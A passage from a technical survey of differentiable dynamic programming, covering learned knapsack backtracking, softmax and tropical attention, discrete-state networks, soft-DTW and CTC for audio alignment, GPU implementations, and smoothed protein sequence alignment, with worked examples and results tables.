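| 16 | 16 | 0.385 (0.889) | 0.906 (0.989) | 0.901 (0.985) | 0.891 (0.975) |
| 16 | 64 | 0.250 (0.943) | 0.438 (0.785) | 0.495 (0.917) | 0.578 (0.957) |
| 32 | 32 | 0.000 (0.656) | 0.177 (0.854) | 0.510 (0.925) | 0.521 (0.933) |
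| 64 | 16 | 0.031 (0.835) | 0.135 (0.824) | 0.615 (0.939) | 0.635 (0.949) |
| 64 | 64 | 0.000 (0.543) | 0.000 (0.448) | 0.000 (0.668) | 0.000 (0.770) |

Imitating the table helps. With 64 items and a capacity of 16, the homogeneous table network found the best packing in more than 60 percent of the problems, compared with 3 percent for direct prediction.

The two kinds of backtracking perform about equally well. At that size, soft backtracking matched 0.635 of the packings and learned backtracking 0.615, a difference of about one problem in 64. The standard deviation across training runs was about 0.1, so the difference is no evidence that either is better. Soft backtracking follows the table without error, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the table.

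With 64 items and a capacity of 64, no method ever found a best packing, even though the table network had an F1 score of 0.861 on individual decisions. Backtracking has to make the right choice in every row. If each choice were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole route would be right 44 percent of the time with 16 rows and 4 percent with 64.

Exact matching is a strict test because swapping one item for another of nearly equal value counts as a failure. KNARsack does not report how much value the wrong packings lost, which relative regret, the metric used in the PyEPO experiments, would measure.

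A high F1 score can also be misleading. With 16 items and a capacity of 64, direct prediction scored 0.943, higher than learned backtracking, and its results were identical in all three runs. This would happen if the network marked every item. The weights average 4.5, so all 16 items fit in about a fifth of the problems, and the best packing usually leaves out only a few items in the rest.

Results were similar on two related problems. In Subset Sum, the task is to find numbers that add up to a target, and in Partition, it is to divide numbers into two groups with equal sums. On Subset Sum, the table method solved every problem at the training size and 99 percent with 64 numbers and a target of 16. With a target of 64, it solved 9 percent, while direct prediction solved 14 percent. On Partition, the table method solved 99 percent of problems with 8 numbers, 4 percent with 16 and none with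 24.

### Why training through soft backtracking failed

The soft results above come from a table network trained only on hints. Požgaj and colleagues wanted to train it through the soft procedure, using the error in the final packing, but the gradients exploded or vanished. They suggest two possible causes, the long chain of multiplied probabilities and the procedure's direct use of single numbers rather than the network's internal vectors.

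KNARsack does not test the first explanation. The following derivation, which does not come from any of the cited papers, shows that the chain can make gradients vanish but not explode.

Pick a cell (i, c) and an item k, and hold every other table entry fixed. The walk visits each row once, so it uses Q(i, c) at most once. The inclusion of item k is therefore a linear function of Q(i, c), with slope

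∂s(k)/∂Q(i, c) = E(i, c) · (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that item k ends up in the packing if the walk reaches the cell and takes item i, and p₀ is the corresponding probability if it skips item i. The mass and the difference between the two probabilities are each at most 1 in size, so the slope is too. Since the masses in a row add up to 1, the sizes of the slopes along that row add up to at most 1, however long the table is.

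In the three-item example, raising the probability of taking C at the last cell lowers A's inclusion probability with a slope of 1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.9, because A no longer fits once C is taken. Raising the probability of taking B at capacity 3 has no effect on A, which fits whether or not B is taken.

The path gradient of the smoothed knapsack has no such limit because its formula divides by the temperature γ, which a learned decision table doesn't have. At γ = 0.05, the slope for two tied packings was −5.

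The slope can still become very small. Suppose the correct packing contains C, but the network assigns a probability of only 0.001 to taking C. Every cell that the walk can reach only by taking C has a mass of at most 0.001, so the error in the packing barely corrects the entries there. Hints don't have this problem, because they supply the right answer for every cell, including those the walk rarely reaches.

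Exploding gradients must originate outside the mass recursion. With squared error on the inclusions, the gradient for any table entry is at most twice the number of items, or 32 for the largest training problems. With a logarithmic loss, the gradient has no upper limit, because the derivative of −log s(k) with respect to s(k) is −1/s(k). This derivative is −1,000 when a required item has an inclusion of 0.001.

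Even this large factor disappears if the network produces Q with a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), whose slope is Q(1 − Q). For the last item, the inclusion is Q itself, so the two factors multiply to −(1 − Q), whose size is at most 1. The same limit holds for the other cells, because the inclusion s(k) is at least E · (Q·p₁ + (1 − Q)·p₀), the part of it that passes through the cell, and dividing the slope of s(k) with respect to x by this amount gives at most 1 in size. Computing the factors separately can still fail, because one may overflow while the other rounds to zero.

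That leaves rounding errors and the table network itself as the main possible causes. The network repeats the same step for each item, so a gradient from the last row can pass backward through 16 steps. If each step multiplied the gradient by 1.5, it would grow about 660-fold, and if each step halved it, only 0.000015 of it would remain. The homogeneous network also lacks the normalization layers and gates that often help keep gradients from becoming too large or too small.

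A simple experiment could show whether a failure comes from the network or the soft procedure. If gradient descent through the soft procedure can fit a table of freely adjustable numbers, but not a network that produces the table, the problem is in the network.

### Why softmax loses its sharpness

Like KNARsack, networks that imitate algorithms often lose accuracy on larger problems. In networks that use attention, one cause is softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that softmax cannot keep its weight on one item as the number of items grows if the scores stay within a fixed range.

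If the highest and lowest of n scores differ by at most δ, no item's weight can exceed exp(δ/γ)/n, so every weight shrinks toward zero as n increases. In the attention layers of Gemma 2B, a language model, δ averaged 5.69 while the model processed about 4,000 tokens of code. At γ = 1, an item that leads all others by this much gets a weight of 0.95 among 16 items, 0.22 among 1,024 and 0.02 among 16,384.

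They also prove that this must happen in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention over all its inputs. The finite vocabulary keeps the scores within a fixed range, however long the input is.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention layer to find the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. It was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out raised accuracy only to 57.7 percent with 1,024 items and 14.0 percent with 16,384.

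Setting the temperature to zero after training does not reliably fix the problem either. On larger sets, the network sometimes gives the wrong item the highest score, and a hard choice then removes any weight the right item still had.

This result does not apply directly to KNARsack, which uses message passing instead of softmax attention, or to a single soft backpointer in the smoothed knapsack, which compares only two options however many items there are. But over a whole table, entropy smoothing is equivalent to one softmax over all packings, and the number of packings can grow exponentially with the number of items. At a fixed temperature, the probability of the best packing can therefore shrink as the problem grows, even if each individual choice still favors one option fairly strongly.

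### Attention that uses a maximum

*Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax attention with maximum and addition, the operations of an ordinary dynamic program. Mathematicians call this pair the tropical semiring.

Ordinary attention scores each item by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and then averages the items' value vectors. Tropical attention first takes logarithms. It then measures the distance between a query q and a key k as the largest entry of q − k minus the smallest. For q = (3, 1) and k = (1, 0), the differences are 2 and 1, so the distance is 1. Adding the same number to every entry of q leaves the distance unchanged. With dᵢⱼ for the distance between query i and key j, each entry of the output is

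the maximum over all items j of ( vⱼ − dᵢⱼ )

where vⱼ is the matching entry of item j's value vector. This has the same form as the recursion for the best score. Hashemi and colleagues prove that suitable weights allow such a network to reproduce any dynamic program of this kind, with one layer per step and one attention unit per node. The proof shows that those weights exist, but not that training will find them.

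Gradients can pass through this layer because it outputs a maximum, like the best score of a knapsack, rather than an argmax. An item below the maximum gets no gradient until it becomes the maximum.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the layer with ordinary softmax and with the adjustable temperature of Veličković and colleagues. They trained small one-layer networks on eleven tasks with inputs of length 8. The tests used length 64, or 16 for the two graph tasks. These are some of the results on longer inputs:

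| Task | Measure | Softmax | Adjustable temperature | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best knapsack value | squared error | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| Fewest coins for an amount | squared error | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Shortest paths | squared error | 37.6 | 38.1 | 20.1 |
| Subset Sum, yes or no | F1 | 18% | 30% | 80% |
| Finding the k-th smallest number | F1 | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Three numbers with a given sum, yes or no | F1 | 81% | 80% | 82% |

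On longer inputs, tropical attention had the best result on all eleven tasks, although the difference was negligible on a few. It was less consistent on inputs of the original length with larger numbers, where the adjustable temperature did better on three tasks. The reported results don't include the spread across training runs.

Its knapsack result is not comparable with KNARsack's because its network predicts only the value of the best packing, not the items in it.

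Another advantage of the maximum is that counting the same solution more than once doesn't change the result. Two identical paths with score a have a maximum of a, but log-sum-exp gives a + γ · log 2. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the maximum partly for this reason. It shows that the maximum is the only way to combine two scores if the result must equal one of them and never be lower than either.

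However, using the right operations does not guarantee success on longer inputs. Lim and Yoshida (*On the Representational Geometry of Dynamic Programs*, 2026) call Tropical Attention "a conspicuous exception" to the usual failures, but they also show that small problems may not determine the larger ones. In their example, one problem allows any subset of three items, while another forbids taking all three. Removing an item from either problem, or setting its cost to zero, leaves the same two-item problem, so examples with two items cannot show which three-item rule is correct.

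### Networks with discrete states

Another way to keep a long calculation accurate is to remove small errors after every step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova force each node of their network into one of a few predefined states, such as "visited" or "not visited". Each node also receives a message from exactly one neighbor, which avoids the blurring caused by averaging several messages. The network handles quantities such as distances separately. It selects whether to keep, move or add them, and ordinary arithmetic carries out the operation.

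Training still needs gradients, so the choices begin soft. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, and the network uses argmax at test time. Lowering the temperature this far would normally make the gradients vanish on difficult examples. Here the hints supply the correct state at every step, so the error doesn't have to pass back through many choices.

After training on graphs with at most 16 nodes, this network solved every test problem for six graph algorithms, including those on graphs with 1,600 nodes. An earlier network, tested on shortest paths at that size, gave the right answer for 84.5 percent of the nodes but got no whole graph right. Without the discrete states, the new network did no better than the earlier ones. Because there are few states, the researchers could check every possible transition and confirm that the trained network is correct for graphs of any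 size.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the idea to insertion sort in 2026. They trained a network on lists of 16 numbers, and it then sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers. The program supplied the result of each comparison, so the network only had to learn what to do with it.

A continuous internal state can make a network fail even if it reproduces every training hint. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network fitted all its hints but failed on deep, dense graphs, where it marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. Clearing its internal state every four steps fixed the failure in five of those six runs.

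Blocking gradients between steps during training prevented the failure in all 23 runs, though not in two variants of the network. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also prevented it. These networks failed on new inputs, and exploding gradients were not the cause, so they don't explain why KNARsack's training failed. But they show that a recurrent network can fail without soft backtracking.

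The discrete networks depend heavily on hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to add a training signal for when each pass of the sorting loop ends. Without it, the network sorted none of the lists correctly, even at length 16. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train networks on final answers alone. They used breadth-first search because it needs few steps and states. None of the networks reached a perfect score. The best ones used their k states to count distance from the starting node, so they failed on nodes more than k steps away.

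## Aligning time series and audio

Recordings rarely come with step-by-step answers like the hints in the previous section, because someone would have to mark when each note or word begins. A score or transcript often already exists, but it gives only their order. A network can learn from the order alone if a dynamic program works out which part of the recording belongs to each note or word. The classic program is dynamic time warping (DTW), which Sakoe and Chiba developed for speech recognition in the 1970s.

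### Dynamic time warping and soft-DTW

DTW matches two sequences that run at different speeds. Let C(i, j) be the cost of matching point i of the first sequence to point j of the second, such as the squared difference between them. An alignment is again a path through a grid, from the two first points to the two last, and each step moves forward by one point in either sequence or in both. DTW finds the alignment with the lowest total cost:

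D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

*Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017) replaces the minimum with a smoothed one, −γ · log( exp(−u₁/γ) + exp(−u₂/γ) + exp(−u₃/γ) ). This is log-sum-exp with the signs reversed, so it is never higher than the true minimum.

The sequences (0, 1, 3) and (0, 3) have five possible alignments. With squared differences and γ = 1, their costs and probabilities are:

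| Matched pairs | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0, 1–0, 3–3 | 1 | 0.936 |
| 0–0, 1–3, 3–3 | 4 | 0.047 |
| 0–0, 1–0, 1–3, 3–3 | 5 | 0.017 |
| 0–0, 1–0, 3–0, 3–3 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0–0, 0–3, 1–3, 3–3 | 13 | 0.000006 |

DTW returns 1 and soft-DTW returns 0.934. The backward pass is the mass recursion on a grid, where each cell has up to three children. The soft backpointer from cell (i+1, j) to cell (i, j), for example, is

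q = exp( (D(i+1, j) − C(i+1, j) − D(i, j)) / γ )

The resulting masses form the soft alignment matrix, which is the expected path under another name:

| | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The middle row adds up to more than 1 because one of the alignments matches the value 1 to both 0 and 3.

To train a network that outputs the first sequence, we need the slope of soft-DTW with respect to each value in that sequence. For xᵢ, this is the sum over all j of 2(xᵢ − yⱼ) times the mass at (i, j). For the middle value it is 2 × 0.953 − 4 × 0.064 = 1.65, so gradient descent lowers that value toward 0. Under ordinary DTW, the slope would jump from 3 to −3 as the middle value passed 1.5, where the best alignment changes, while soft-DTW makes the same change gradually.

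Researchers had used smoothed alignment recursions since the 1970s, but computing the average alignment with a forward recursion takes time proportional to the square of the number of cells in the table. For two series of 100 points, that is on the order of 100 million operations, while the backward pass needs about 10,000.

Cuturi and Blondel tested soft-DTW on averaging, which means finding the series with the lowest total DTW distance to ten others. They used 79 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, and scored every result with ordinary DTW. With γ = 0.001, soft-DTW beat the usual averaging method on 97 percent of the datasets when started from random series and on 90 percent when started from the pointwise mean. With γ = 1, those figures fell to 41 and 4 percent, although the averages looked smoother and more typical of the data. Some smoothing therefore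 helps the search escape poor solutions, but too much moves the objective too far from ordinary DTW.

In a second test, a small network predicted the last 40 percent of each series from the rest. Cuturi and Blondel ranked five training losses from 1 (best) to 5. When they scored the predictions with DTW, soft-DTW at γ = 0.001 averaged 1.87 and squared error averaged 3.46. When they scored by squared error, soft-DTW averaged 3.99 and squared error averaged 1.05. Soft-DTW is thus a better training loss only if small shifts in timing don't matter.

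### Training through the alignment

All of these uses need only the value gradient. Mensch and Blondel tested the path gradient in 2018 on Bach10, a set of ten pieces with recordings, scores and annotated alignments. A linear classifier estimated which note was sounding in each short frame of audio. The cost of matching a frame to a note was the negative logarithm of that note's probability, and the smoothed program turned these costs into a soft alignment.

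The training loss compared running totals of the soft alignment matrix with those of the correct one. For two discrete alignments, this measures the area between their paths, so small alignment errors produce a lower loss than large ones. The loss's gradient has to pass through the soft alignment to reach the classifier. After training, Mensch and Blondel used ordinary DTW to produce a discrete alignment.

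They trained on nine pieces and tested on the tenth, rotating through all ten. The mean deviation from the correct alignment on the held-out pieces was 1.07 (standard deviation 0.61), compared with 3.69 (standard deviation 2.85) for a classifier trained beforehand without the alignment step. Random costs gave 14.64. The advantage remained even though training used soft alignments and testing used hard ones. But ten pieces are a small test, and the results varied widely. The deviation on the training pieces was only 0.17, which suggests that even this linear classifier overfitted.

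### A bias from counting alignments

Soft-DTW falls below the true minimum by an amount that depends on how many alignments have a total distance close to that minimum. Two identical constant sequences of length 2 have three alignments, each with a total distance of 0, so soft-DTW at γ = 1 is −log 3, or about −1.10. At length 10, there are 1,462,563 alignments and the result is about −14.2. A perfect match thus gets a negative value, which becomes more negative as the sequences get longer.

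The offset affects training because it varies with the values in the series, which partly determine how many alignments have a small total difference. A constant offset would have no gradient. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (Blondel, Mensch and Vert, 2020) proves that with squared differences, the series closest to a given series under soft-DTW is never that series itself.

The sequence (0, 1) shows why. Compared with itself at γ = 1, it has one alignment with a cost of 0 and two with a cost of 1, so soft-DTW is −0.55. Comparing it with (0.2, 0.8) raises the cost of the diagonal alignment from 0 to 0.08 but lowers that of the other two from 1 to 0.72, and soft-DTW falls to −0.64. A network trained to reproduce (0, 1) would therefore learn to output roughly (0.2, 0.8). At γ = 0.1 the shift is only about 0.00005, but at higher temperatures the bias can flatten real features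 of a series. Blondel and colleagues note that this denoising can also be useful.

Their corrected version subtracts what each series scores against itself:

divergence(X, Y) = softDTW(X, Y) − ½ · softDTW(X, X) − ½ · softDTW(Y, Y)

This is zero for identical series. For (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1), it is −0.64 + 0.44 + 0.28, or about 0.07 using the unrounded terms, so the distorted copy no longer scores as closer than an identical one.

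Blondel and colleagues prove that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only for identical series, when the matching cost is either the absolute difference between single numbers or a modified squared distance. For the ordinary squared distance, which they use in all their experiments, they prove only that the gradient is zero when the series are identical. They conjecture from numerical tests that the other two properties also hold for this cost.

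They compared the measures on 84 UCR datasets by giving each series the label of its nearest neighbor. The divergence reached at least 99 percent of DTW's accuracy on 93 percent of the datasets, while DTW reached 99 percent of the divergence's accuracy on only 39 percent. Against plain soft-DTW, the corresponding figures were 87 and 53 percent. Giving every alignment equal weight, as happens at a very high temperature, was much less accurate than DTW.

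Blondel and colleagues also tried dropping the entropy term and using only the average cost of a random alignment, with the same correction. This version needs the slower path gradient and performed slightly worse overall than the soft-DTW divergence.

### Charging for each stretch

DTW adds no separate penalty for stretching a sequence. Move-split-merge (MSM), an alternative from 2013, adds one whenever an alignment moves forward in only one sequence. The penalty is a constant c if the new value lies between its predecessor and the value it is matched to in the other sequence. Otherwise, it is c plus the distance from the new value to the nearer of those two. With c = 1, a predecessor of 1 and a matched value of 4, a new value of 2 gives a penalty of 1, and a new value of 6 gives a penalty of 3.

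Smoothing the minimum doesn't make this program differentiable, because the "between" rule switches abruptly. Holder and Bagnall (2026), in *Soft-MSM*, replace the rule with a gate:

g = ½ · ( 1 − u / √(u² + ε) ), where u = (x − y)(x − z)

Here x is the new value, y its predecessor and z the matched value. If x lies between y and z, u is negative and g is close to 1. Otherwise, g is close to 0. The penalty for the step is c plus (1 − g) times the smoothed minimum of the two squared distances. Squared distances replace absolute distances because absolute distances have a kink at zero.

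The result is differentiable everywhere, but Holder and Bagnall set ε to 10⁻¹², so the gate is almost a step function. Suppose γ = 1, y and z are 1 apart, and x moves past y, out of the interval. The smoothed minimum of 0 and 1 is −0.31, so the cost of the alignment step drops by 0.31 almost at once, although leaving the interval should never lower the cost. The drop shrinks as γ falls.

Averages from Soft-MSM had a lower MSM cost than those from the standard MSM method on 97 percent of 112 UCR datasets at γ = 0.01, 95 percent at γ = 0.1 and 7 percent at γ = 1. Holder and Bagnall also repeated Cuturi and Blondel's averaging test on this larger collection and got similar results. When they used the averages to group similar series, Soft-MSM was on average more than 2 percent more accurate than soft-DTW. That comparison didn't include ordinary MSM, so it doesn't separate the benefit of smoothing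 from the advantage MSM often has over DTW.

The path-counting bias remains but is smaller, because each detour now adds to the path's cost. For two identical constant sequences of length 2, with c = 1 and γ = 1, Soft-MSM gives −0.43, compared with −1.10 for soft-DTW. The same correction makes the value zero. However, the proof that the soft-DTW divergence is non-negative doesn't carry over, because it requires costs that compare one point from each series, and an MSM step depends on three points. Holder and Bagnall describe non-negativity as proven for soft-DTW with squared distances, although Blondel and colleagues left that case open.

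### Connectionist temporal classification

Speech recognition has long used a different loss for the same problem. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, trains a network on the correct labels in order, without their timing. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every label and for an extra symbol called the blank. A label path has one symbol per frame. Merging consecutive repeats and then deleting the blanks turns the path into a label sequence.

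Suppose the correct sequence is A, B and the recording has three frames. Five label paths give this sequence: AAB, ABB, A–B, AB– and –AB, where the dash is the blank. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. If the network gives A, B and the blank probability 1/3 each in every frame, each path has probability 1/27, so the total is 5/27 and the loss is 1.69.

The blank separates repeated labels. The path AAA stands for a single A, so the only three-frame path for the sequence A, A is A–A.

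The network also tends to predict the blank in most frames. Suppose the correct sequence is a single label in a recording of 100 frames. The label occupies one unbroken run, with blanks in all the other frames, which allows 5,050 paths. If an untrained network gives the label and the blank equal probability, all the paths are equally likely and the run lasts 34 frames on average. The other 66 frames are blank, so training raises the blank's probability overall. Once the blank has a probability of 0.9 in every frame, the average run lasts only 1.1 frames. Training then pushes the network toward a single spike for each label, surrounded by blanks. This is harmless if only the order of the labels matters, but it makes the output a poor record of how long each label lasts.

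### One algorithm for both losses

Zeitler and Müller (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on CTC and Soft-DTW Using Differentiable DTW*, show that CTC and soft-DTW are two settings of the same program. If the cost of matching a frame to a symbol is the negative logarithm of its probability, then the total cost of a label path is the negative logarithm of the path's probability. Adding up the path probabilities and taking the negative logarithm is then exactly the smoothed minimum at γ = 1. Only the allowed alignments differ:

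| | Soft-DTW | CTC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | any positive γ | 1 |
| Target sequence | the labels | the labels, with a blank before, between and after them |
| Allowed steps | next frame, next label, or both | next frame, staying on the same symbol, moving to the next one or skipping a blank |
| Start | first frame with first label | first frame with first blank or first label |
| End | last frame with last label | last frame with last label or last blank |

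CTC may skip a blank only if the labels on either side of it differ. For the sequence A, B and three frames, CTC and soft-DTW each have five alignments, but the two sets differ. Soft-DTW's are AAB, ABB and three in which one frame matches both A and B.

Mensch and Blondel's graph recursion already covers both cases in principle. Zeitler and Müller add a practical program, differentiable DTW, with adjustable steps, start cells, end cells and step weights. Each weight multiplies the cost of the cell that the step enters, so an infinite weight forbids the step. They could change these settings one at a time to go from CTC to soft-DTW and see which parts mattered.

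### What the blank does for accuracy

In their first experiment, a small convolutional network estimated the main melody in recordings of classical music. The dataset contains 2,067 themes, about five hours of audio. The network estimated which of the twelve pitch classes (C, C sharp and so on, in any octave) the melody was playing, about 25 times per second. The training data gave the notes of each theme in order but not their timing. The table shows the share of frames with the correct pitch class, averaged over five training runs:

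| Training method | Correct frames |
|---|---|
| CTC | 47.3% |
| CTC with blanks at double cost | 55.5% |
| CTC with blanks forbidden, except between repeated notes | 58.8% |
| Soft-DTW | 64.8% |
| Soft-DTW with only one note per frame | 65.7% |
| Hard DTW, realigned at every training step | 65.3% |
| Exact timing for every note | 67.6% |

Accuracy rises as the blank's influence falls. But measuring accuracy frame by frame puts CTC at a disadvantage, because when it predicts the right note as a spike surrounded by blanks, most of the note's frames still count as wrong. When Zeitler and Müller used the outputs to find a piece from its theme, CTC and soft-DTW both ranked the right recording first for 87.0 percent of the queries.

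Hard DTW aligns the notes with the network's current output and then trains on that alignment as if it were correct. No gradient passes through the alignment, yet hard DTW's frame accuracy is as good as soft-DTW's. Smoothing made a clearer difference when Zeitler and Müller converted the outputs into a list of notes. Hard alignment then produced substantially more errors, probably because it creates short stray notes that barely affect frame accuracy.

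CTC gave the best lists, with an error rate of 21.2 percent in its best run. Zeitler and Müller calculated this rate by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each list, relative to its length. Beam search, which tracks several candidate lists and adds up the paths that lead to each one, reduced the best rate to 18.9 percent but made every method except standard CTC worse. Without a blank to fill uncertain frames, the candidates include notes that aren't there. Soft-DTW also cannot represent the same note played twice in a row, because both notes produce one continuous stretch of the same pitch class. It would need a separate output that marks the start of each note.

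### Keeping training stable

The second experiment used nine recorded versions of Schubert's song cycle *Winterreise*, about eleven hours of voice and piano. Several notes can sound at once, so the network estimated each pitch class separately. Two versions served as the test set, so the network was tested on new performances of songs it had already trained on.

CTC had a median F-measure of about 0.81, but results varied widely across its five runs. Doubling the penalty for blanks prevented all five from reaching a stable solution. Zeitler and Müller suspect that the network still depended on the blank to keep its alignments stable, but that the penalty for long stretches of it was now too high. Forbidding blanks gave better and more consistent results than standard CTC, and removing them from the network's output gave slightly better results still.

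Soft-DTW had a different weakness. It assigned far too much of the recording to some notes and only a few frames to others. In 2024, Zeitler, Krause and Müller found that reducing the weight of the step that repeats a note improves the alignments. Suppose a note lasts 40 frames and matches each with a cost of 0.5. At full weight, the total cost is 20, so moving early to a note that happens to have a lower cost can reduce the total substantially. If each of the 39 repeat steps has a weight of 0.1, the total is only 2.45. The weight also multiplies the gradient, so the frames reached by a repeat step contribute only a tenth as much to training.

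With this change, soft-DTW reached an F-measure of over 0.84 in its best run, almost as high as with training on exact timing and higher than the best run with hard alignment. Applying the same weight to CTC raised its median score here, but some runs failed. On the melody task, it often prevented CTC from learning at all. Zeitler and Müller conclude that the blank and the low repeat weight both stabilize training but can interfere with each other.

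Soft-DTW with a low repeat weight therefore suits identifying what is sounding at each moment, while CTC suits producing a list of labels, especially one with repeats. Soft-DTW also works with real-valued targets, and it can be used to fine-tune an existing network that has no output for CTC's blank label.

### Memory and speed on a graphics processor

An alignment table for two sequences of 512 points has 262,144 cells. Each cell depends only on its neighbors above, to the left and diagonally between them, so all cells whose row and column numbers add up to the same total can be computed simultaneously. A graphics processor can therefore fill the table in 1,023 sequential steps. The first open-source program to do this for soft-DTW, which Maghoumi published in 2020, uses a lot of memory and cannot handle sequences longer than 1,024 points on the graphics processor.

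Shapira Weber and Freifeld (2026), in *SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch*, present a replacement with two modes. One stores the table of distances between points, and the other recomputes each distance when it is needed. The table shows peak memory and running time for a forward and backward pass on 32 pairs of sequences, with 64 numbers per point:

| Length | Maghoumi's program | New program, distances stored | New program, distances recomputed |
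|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 534 MB, 13.4 ms | 35 MB, 2.4 ms | 28 MB, 57.9 ms |
| 512 | 8,256 MB, 2,791 ms | 257 MB, 41.8 ms | 161 MB, 429.5 ms |
| 1,024 | out of memory | 946 MB, 189.3 ms | 562 MB, 2,877 ms |
| 2,048 | out of memory | 3,672 MB, 1,069 ms | 2,134 MB, 13,319 ms |

Shapira Weber and Freifeld report memory savings of up to 98 percent, but at length 512, storing the distances already saves 97 percent. Nearly all of the older program's 8,256 MB appears to come from four copies of an array that holds all 64 coordinate differences for every pair of points. Each copy takes 2,048 MB. The new program avoids creating this array by computing the distances with a matrix multiplication.

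Recomputing the distances reduces memory use by another 37 percent at length 512 but takes ten times as long. Shapira Weber and Freifeld describe the slowdown as 10 to 15 times, but their measurements, including those for 16 pairs, range from about 9 to 26 times. Recomputation therefore makes sense mainly when the version that stores the distances doesn't fit in memory.

The speed advantage over the older program also needs careful interpretation. At length 512, the new program is 67 times faster with 32 pairs but only 5 times faster with 16. The test card, a GTX 1080, has 8 GB of memory, so the older program probably ran out of memory in the larger test and was moving data back and forth.

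CTC needs much less time and memory in practice. In Zeitler and Müller's measurements, the version built into PyTorch took about one millisecond. For long sequences, it used about 180 times less memory than their own program and 580 times less than Maghoumi's. The algorithms are nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from years of code optimization.

### Where numerical errors come from

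The new program also computes the backward pass with logarithms. Shapira Weber and Freifeld explain that at temperatures below about 0.1, the older program has to take the exponential of large positive numbers, which overflow and spoil the gradient. The numbers in question are the exponents of the soft backpointers:

(D(i+1, j) − C(i+1, j) − D(i, j)) / γ

A soft backpointer is a probability, so in exact arithmetic these exponents cannot be positive at any temperature. Errors near the edge of the table are a more likely cause. Programs usually surround the table with infinite values to block steps that would leave it. Subtracting one infinity from another gives an undefined result, which can spread through the rest of the backward pass.

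Rounding can also push an exponent above zero. Near 10,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. At γ = 0.001, an error of that size changes the exponent by 1 and multiplies the soft backpointer by 2.7. This distorts the gradient but is far from an overflow, which requires an exponent of about 89. At γ = 0.1, rounding alone would cause an overflow only if the total costs were around 100 million.

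Logarithms keep very small masses from rounding to zero, but the new backward pass still starts from the same differences, so it has the same rounding errors. Zeitler and Müller's program avoids the subtraction by saving the soft backpointers during the forward pass, when softmax produces them directly as numbers between 0 and 1. Storing three per cell takes about 100 MB for 32 pairs of sequences of length 512.

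## Aligning protein sequences

Dynamic time warping matches every point of one sequence to at least one point of the other, but protein alignment has to leave some positions unmatched. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and it can gain, lose or replace residues as it evolves. An alignment pairs up the corresponding residues of two related proteins, which lets biologists apply what they know about one protein to the other. Iovino and Ye (2024) note in *Protein embedding based alignment* that accuracy drops quickly once fewer than 20 to 35 percent of the residues are identical, a range known as the twilight zone.

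In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained networks through softened alignment programs. Two systems, DeepBLAST and DEDAL, learned from known alignments. Petti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) instead passed the soft alignment to another model and found that worse alignments can produce better predictions (*End-to-end learning of multiple sequence alignments with differentiable Smith–Waterman*).

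### Gaps and partial matches

The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, from 1970, aligns two whole sequences:

V(i, j) = max( V(i−1, j−1) + S(i, j), V(i−1, j) − g, V(i, j−1) − g )

Here S(i, j) is the score for matching residue i of the first protein to residue j of the second, and g is the gap penalty for leaving a residue unmatched. The three options are to match the two residues, skip one in the first protein, or skip one in the second.

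In the protein chains WKC and WC, each letter stands for an amino acid. Suppose each pair of identical amino acids scores 2, each pair of different ones scores −1, and each gap scores −1. The best alignment matches W to W and C to C and pairs K with a gap, for a score of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

A single mutation can insert or delete several residues at once, so most programs penalize opening a gap more than extending it. Iovino and Ye use penalties of 11 and 1, which gives a gap of five residues a total penalty of 15, compared with 55 for five separate one-residue gaps. To track whether a gap is already open, the program keeps one table for alignments that end in a match and two for alignments that end in a gap, one for each sequence.

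Two long proteins may share only one region. The Smith–Waterman algorithm, from 1981, finds the region that matches best. It adds a fourth option, 0, which starts the alignment afresh, and its final score is the highest value anywhere in the table. If ten unrelated residues precede WKC, the Needleman–Wunsch score falls from 3 to −7, but the Smith–Waterman score stays at 3.

### A soft start and a soft end

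Smoothing Needleman–Wunsch requires no changes to the method, because every path still runs from one corner of the table to the other. In smoothed Smith–Waterman, the start and end of the path are also uncertain. The smoothed choice between 0 and the other options gives the probability that the alignment starts at a cell, and a softmax over the table gives the probability that it ends there. The graph therefore needs extra edges with a score of 0 from the start node to every match and from every match to the end node. With these edges added, the forward and backward passes work as before.

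Smoothing also changes what the program counts. An alignment with a useless gap at one end never beats the trimmed version, so the maximum ignores it, but log-sum-exp includes it. Reifenrath, van Kempen and colleagues (2026), in *LoL-align*, avoid this by letting only a match start an alignment:

M(i, j) = ( M(i−1, j−1) + E(i−1, j−1) + F(i−1, j−1) + 1 ) · exp( S(i, j)/γ )

M, E and F are the sums of exp(score/γ) over partial alignments that end in a match, a gap in one sequence and a gap in the other, respectively. The 1 is exp(0), the soft version of the option to start a new alignment.

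With this rule, WKC and WC have nine local alignments. At γ = 1, their probabilities are:

| Matched pairs | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| W–W, C–C | 3 | 0.481 |
| W–W | 2 | 0.177 |
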